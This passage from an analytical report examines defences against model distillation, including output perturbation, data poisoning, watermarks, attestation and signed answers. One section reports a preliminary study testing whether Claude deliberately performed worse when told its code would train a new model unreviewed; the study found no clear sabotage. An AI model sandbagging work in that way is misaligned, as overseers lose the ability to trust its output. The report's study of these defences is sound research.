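Here $p_T(x)$ is the probability that the teacher normally gives token $x$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. This part of the formula keeps the teacher's preferred tokens likely. The other part adds a bonus, scaled by $\lambda$, for tokens that would harm a student. $\Delta(x)$ estimates how much training on $x$ would increase a student's error on a chosen task.

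The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It works out which change to the proxy's weights would most quickly increase the proxy's error on the task, then makes a second copy with its weights moved slightly in that direction. For each token, it compares the two copies:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(x) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(x)}{\epsilon},$$

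where $\epsilon$ is the size of the move. A token gets a positive value if the worse copy finds it more likely than the original does. Training a student to write that token tends to move the student's weights in the harmful direction too. The proxy and the student don't have to come from the same family. In the original experiments the proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model.

The example of Australia's capital shows why the defence affects customers. At temperature 1, the teacher gave Canberra a probability of 0.87 and Sydney 0.12. If Sydney gets a bonus of 1 and the other tokens get none, Canberra falls to 0.72 and Sydney rises to 0.27. The text becomes less useful to a distiller partly because the teacher now gives the wrong answer more than twice as often.

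Libon and colleagues examined this trade-off on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. At the settings that preserved most of the teacher's ability, the student lost about 40% in accuracy while the teacher lost about 20%. The method harmed the student far more than raising the temperature would have for the same loss in the teacher's accuracy. Even so, few customers would willingly pay for a model that had lost so much accuracy.

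A lossless form of antidistillation sampling would leave the probability of every individual answer unchanged, so a customer who asked a question once would get the same quality as before. It could change only how separate answers relate to one another. For example, a provider could reuse the same random numbers whenever a prompt was repeated. Someone who asked about Australia's capital a thousand times would then get the same answer every time, and couldn't estimate the teacher's probabilities from the counts. But a distiller who asked a million different questions once each would lose little, and an honest customer who wanted several versions of a poem would have to reword the request.

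### DistillGuard's test of nine defences

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler defences that change a teacher's answers. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang applied each defence to these answers, then trained a separate Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student on each altered version and another on the unaltered answers.

In three of the defences, another model paraphrased the answers, with more freedom to reorganise them each time. Three more replaced a share of the answers with plausible but deliberately wrong ones, a technique called data poisoning. The remaining defences removed the working or cut off long answers. In the table, "loss to customers" is the average proportional fall in the teacher's scores on the three tests.

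| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation, out of 10 | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
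| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the step-by-step working from answers was the only defence that had a large effect on any of the student's scores, and it affected only mathematics. Poisoning the answers hurt honest customers more than the student. When 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to about 60%, but the student's fell by little more than one point. Jiang suggests that code is hard to protect because a working program already contains the logic of its solution.

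Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The programming test has 164 problems, so the rise from 91.5% to 93.9% under the heaviest poisoning is only four more correct solutions. That is too few to conclude that poisoned data improves a student's programming.

A more serious weakness of the experiment is that Jiang doesn't report the student's scores before distillation. Alibaba had reported 75.5% for the same Qwen2.5 model on MATH, the larger collection from which the 500 mathematics problems came. The two tests may have used different instructions or scoring, but the unaltered answers may not have improved the student's mathematics at all. If they didn't, the experiment couldn't show whether paraphrasing or poisoning prevents a gain.

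The result for removing the working is also hard to interpret. The defence lowered the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, but deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change its final answer. The software may often have deleted the answer too, or left it in a form the test couldn't read. If so, the student may have done badly because many of its training examples were damaged, rather than because they lacked reasoning. A commercial provider that hides its model's private reasoning usually still shows a complete answer with an explanation, so its customers should lose much less than Jiang's figure of 31.1% suggests.

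Jiang concludes that none of the nine defences protects the teacher broadly with little downside for its customers. This fits the results, but they come from one teacher and one student in the same model family, and they assume a distiller who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back.

### What a defence assumes about the distiller

A claim that a defence works means little without an account of what the distiller can do. Libon and colleagues propose describing this with a threat model of three parts, written $(Q, D, P)$:

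- $Q$, the query budget, is the total number of requests the distiller can send to the teacher.
- $D$, the data budget, is the number of different prompts the distiller has.
- $P$, the interface profile, describes what the distiller can send, what the provider does to the model's output, and what the provider returns.

A distiller's prompt budget can differ from its request budget because good prompts may be harder to get than answers. A distiller with 5,000 prompts and 20,000 requests could send every prompt four times, while one with 20,000 prompts and 5,000 requests would have to choose which prompts to send. Libon and colleagues don't count anything the distiller does on its own computers towards the budget, since the provider can't control it.

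Libon and colleagues found that whether antidistillation sampling appeared to work depended on the assumptions under which they tested it. They warn that without testing under different assumptions, a company or regulator could rely on a defence that had been tested only against a weak opponent.

The framework also helps explain how defences can support each other. Account checks and usage limits reduce the query budget, while removing a feature from the API changes the interface profile. For example, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic no longer lets customers write the beginning of the model's reply. Because interface profiles can differ, a defence that changes answers may work well on one company's API and poorly on another's.

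### What honest customers and permitted distillers lose

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's new safeguards have a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even a rate that low could affect customers who send many requests. If a filter blocked exactly 0.1% of harmless requests, independently, a customer who sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of having at least one blocked. Under Anthropic's new policy, the customer might also have to pay for a blocked request.

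KultureGeek reports that some developers have had to adapt their software to Anthropic's new handling of reasoning. People who rely on a model for medical or financial work lose a way to check how it reached its answer, although a reasoning trace was never a completely reliable explanation. The provider also loses income. The Tribune reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million.

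Hidden countermeasures can make customers suspicious even if they cause no harm. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic's API could add fake tool definitions (descriptions of outside programs the model can call) to a session without telling the user. Anyone who recorded such a session as training data would also record the fake definitions.

Some users have gone further and suspected that Claude deliberately does poor work on AI research. unwire.hk's *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026) describes a preliminary study by Xinya Du, who gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same programming tasks with different instructions. One test involved making code run faster on graphics processors. In its first round, Claude succeeded 92% of the time with no extra information, and 69% of the time when told that the code would help train a new model and that no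 person would review it. The average time rose from 608 to 865 seconds.

When Du repeated the test on a larger scale, the gap in success narrowed, and it was no longer clear whether there was a real decline. Claude also found the correct fix in all 81 trials of a separate debugging task. The study therefore doesn't show sabotage. It also provides little evidence about how Anthropic's defences affect distillers, because Du didn't distil a model.

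Customers with permission to distil want exactly the material that the defences withhold or degrade. A provider can exempt them by giving approved accounts unaltered answers or fuller reasoning. But that makes the approval process more important, since an impostor who got an approved account would receive the best training data. Exemptions also favour companies large enough to negotiate them over academics and small developers.

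### Why anti-distillation measures don't stop relabelling

None of the measures described so far would have helped the customers of service H, the reseller whose GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B. If the fingerprint was right, someone was running a genuine Qwen model under another name. This required no answers from OpenAI, so OpenAI had no suspicious traffic to detect and no answers to alter, and even making distillation impossible would not have prevented the substitution.

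Account bans can do more against relaying. If Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, banning the accounts it used would have stopped it from doing so. But Moonshot could have switched to another provider, and its customers would not have learned from the ban that their requests had gone to Claude.

To detect a false identity, a customer needs evidence about the answer they received. The fingerprint tests described earlier provide some of this evidence, but they are sometimes wrong, so they are better for choosing which services to investigate than for checking each reply.

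### Attestation with secure hardware

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) finds serious weaknesses in tests based on a model's text and discusses secure hardware as a stronger alternative. Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, designed to prevent even the computer's owner from reading or changing the program while it runs. Nvidia's H100 and some later data-centre chips support this.

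Before the model starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, a short string that would be different if even one weight changed. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the hardware returns a statement containing that number and the hash, signed with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old statement. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the model they ordered. If the statement also includes an encryption key that exists only inside the protected area, the customer can open a connection that ends there and know that the answers come from the software the hardware hashed.

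This procedure, called attestation, would expose a provider that loaded Qwen in place of GPT-4o-mini, or Llama weights stored at lower precision than advertised. It could also expose the relaying that Anthropic alleges, because a connection that ended inside attested Kimi software couldn't carry answers from Claude if that software couldn't forward requests. For closed models, the developer could publish the hash and keep the weights secret.

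Attestation doesn't show how the weights were trained, so a distilled model with a false history would pass as long as its hash matched. It also doesn't hinder distillation. A laboratory that bought Claude's answers from a data vendor might even welcome attestation, because it would show that the vendor hadn't sold the laboratory text from a cheaper model.

Attestation also relies on the hardware being secure against its owner, who may be the dishonest party. The TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. With the right keys, an owner could sign false statements. Attestation isn't absolute proof, but it would still make deception much harder than typing a different model name into a web page.

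Cai and colleagues note that secure hardware involves performance trade-offs and depends on providers adopting it. A dishonest reseller has no reason to adopt it. Customers could refuse to buy from services without attestation, but people who use resellers because they have no official access may have little choice.

### Signed answers

A developer can also sign each answer digitally, which requires no special hardware at the reseller. OpenAI, for example, could use a secret key to sign the prompt, the answer, the model's name and its settings together. Anyone could then use OpenAI's public key to check that none of these had changed. A reseller couldn't produce a valid OpenAI signature for an answer from Qwen, or reduce the model's reasoning without changing the signed settings.

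These signatures would be particularly useful to researchers who buy access through intermediaries. They could publish the signatures with their results so that readers could check which model OpenAI had named. Each signature would have to cover the whole prompt. Otherwise, a reseller could add its own instructions and present the answer as a reply to the customer's question alone.

A signature shows who vouches for an answer, but not whether the signer is honest. If Moonshot relayed a request to Claude, it could sign Claude's answer as Kimi's with its own key. Signed answers therefore protect customers from resellers, while attestation can also partly protect them from a developer that misdescribes its own service.

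### Disclosing endpoints and teachers

Some information that helps customers can be provided without cryptography. A service that combines several models can name the company and model behind each answer, as OpenRouter does when it discloses its routing. Researchers can record the endpoint, model version and date in their papers. If the projects that used shadow APIs had done this, readers could at least have identified which results needed checking.

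Developers can make a student model's origin known by naming its teachers in the model's title, as DeepSeek did for the models it distilled from R1, or in its documentation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's 2025 template for these summaries covers synthetic data and the models that generated it.

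A developer's list of the models it learned from is only as reliable as the developer. The list may also be incomplete, because the developer may not know which models wrote all of its data. A useful disclosure form would let developers distinguish the teachers they chose from models whose text they may have collected by accident. A specific false answer would also be much easier to challenge than silence.

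### Watermarks that survive training

If a developer conceals which teacher model it used, the teacher's owner may be able to find traces of it with a watermark, a statistical pattern the owner adds to the teacher's text. In a well-known 2023 method, Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a secret key and the preceding text to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list" at each step, and make the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting green tokens.

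Suppose the list contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, and a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones. The evidence for a watermark is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 green tokens. A text with 560 has $z \approx 3.8$, and fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary texts of that length would score that high by chance.

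A student trained on watermarked text can pick up a weak version of the same preference. If it chooses green tokens 51% of the time, 1,000 tokens give $z \approx 0.6$, which could easily arise by chance, but 100,000 tokens give $z \approx 6.3$. The owner can therefore make up for a weak pattern by collecting more text.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports detecting that a student had trained on watermarked answers, with a p-value below 0.00001, even when only 5% of its training text carried the watermark. The teacher model's owner will find this harder if they can only see the student's answers through an API, or if the student's maker has trained it further on other data.

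Distillers can also remove the watermarks a student model inherits from its teacher. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this while keeping most of what the student had learned. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a developer didn't use a particular teacher. Finding one is much stronger evidence that the teacher's text reached the student, but it doesn't show that the developer sought out that text or lacked permission to use it.

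Watermarks seem to have little effect on ordinary customers. Google compared nearly 20 million Gemini answers with and without its SynthID-Text watermark and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. Watermarks work less well on text that leaves the model few choices, such as short factual answers and some computer code, and distillers often want code. A model distilled with permission may also inherit the watermark, so the original model's owner would need to keep a record of the permission, or it might accuse its own customer of copying.

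### Testing the finished model

Anthropic and OpenAI both justify their defences partly by citing the danger of student models that lack adequate safeguards. Preventing unauthorised distillation may reduce that danger, but models distilled with permission can also lose safeguards, and a developer can build a dangerous model without a teacher.

A government or independent laboratory can address the danger directly by testing the finished model, whatever its source. The tests would cover what the model can do as well as whether it refuses harmful requests, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The Tribune reports that a US centre assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete working attacks on software. The testers reached that conclusion without needing to settle whether Zhipu had distilled Claude, and the finding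 would be just as worrying if Zhipu had developed the abilities alone.

If regulators choose which models to test by the amount of computing used in training, they could miss a capable student model, because distillation lets a developer reach a given ability with less computing. Testing the model's abilities would catch such a student, but thorough tests are expensive, especially for small developers. Regulators could begin with a short screening test and require further testing only for models that do well on dangerous tasks.

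Testing a model doesn't compensate the owner of its teacher or show customers where the model came from. Testing also has to happen before the developer publishes the weights, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### Matching defences to problems

The table pairs each problem with the defences that address it directly.

| Problem | Defence | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access without permission | Account checks, detection of coordinated traffic, bans | Anthropic reports 90–99% fewer reasoning tokens extracted, on its own platform and by its own count | Honest customers wrongly blocked; lost revenue |
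| Students learning from reasoning | Summaries, and filters against extraction | Success in OpenAI's internal test fell from 54.0% to 0.2% | Customers can't inspect the full reasoning |
| Students learning from answers | Antidistillation sampling | Student lost about 40% in accuracy; the verdict depends on the assumed distiller | Teacher lost about 20% in accuracy |
| Students learning from answers | Paraphrasing, poisoning, length limits | Little effect in Jiang's test, which had no score for the student before distillation | Teacher's scores fell by 1.4–9.8% |
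| A reseller giving a false model name | Signed answers | A valid signature shows that the developer vouched for the answer | Developers must issue signatures and resellers must pass them on |
| Any provider running a different model | Attestation | Shows which weights ran, if the hardware is secure | Special hardware; trust in the chip's manufacturer |
| Undisclosed teacher | Disclosure rules | Depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge | Record-keeping |
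| Undisclosed teacher | Watermarks | Detectable when 5% of the training text carried one, but distillers can remove them | Permitted students may carry the pattern too |
| Missing safeguards | Safety tests of any capable model | Testers assessed GLM-5.3's cyber abilities without needing to know its history | Expensive, especially for small developers |
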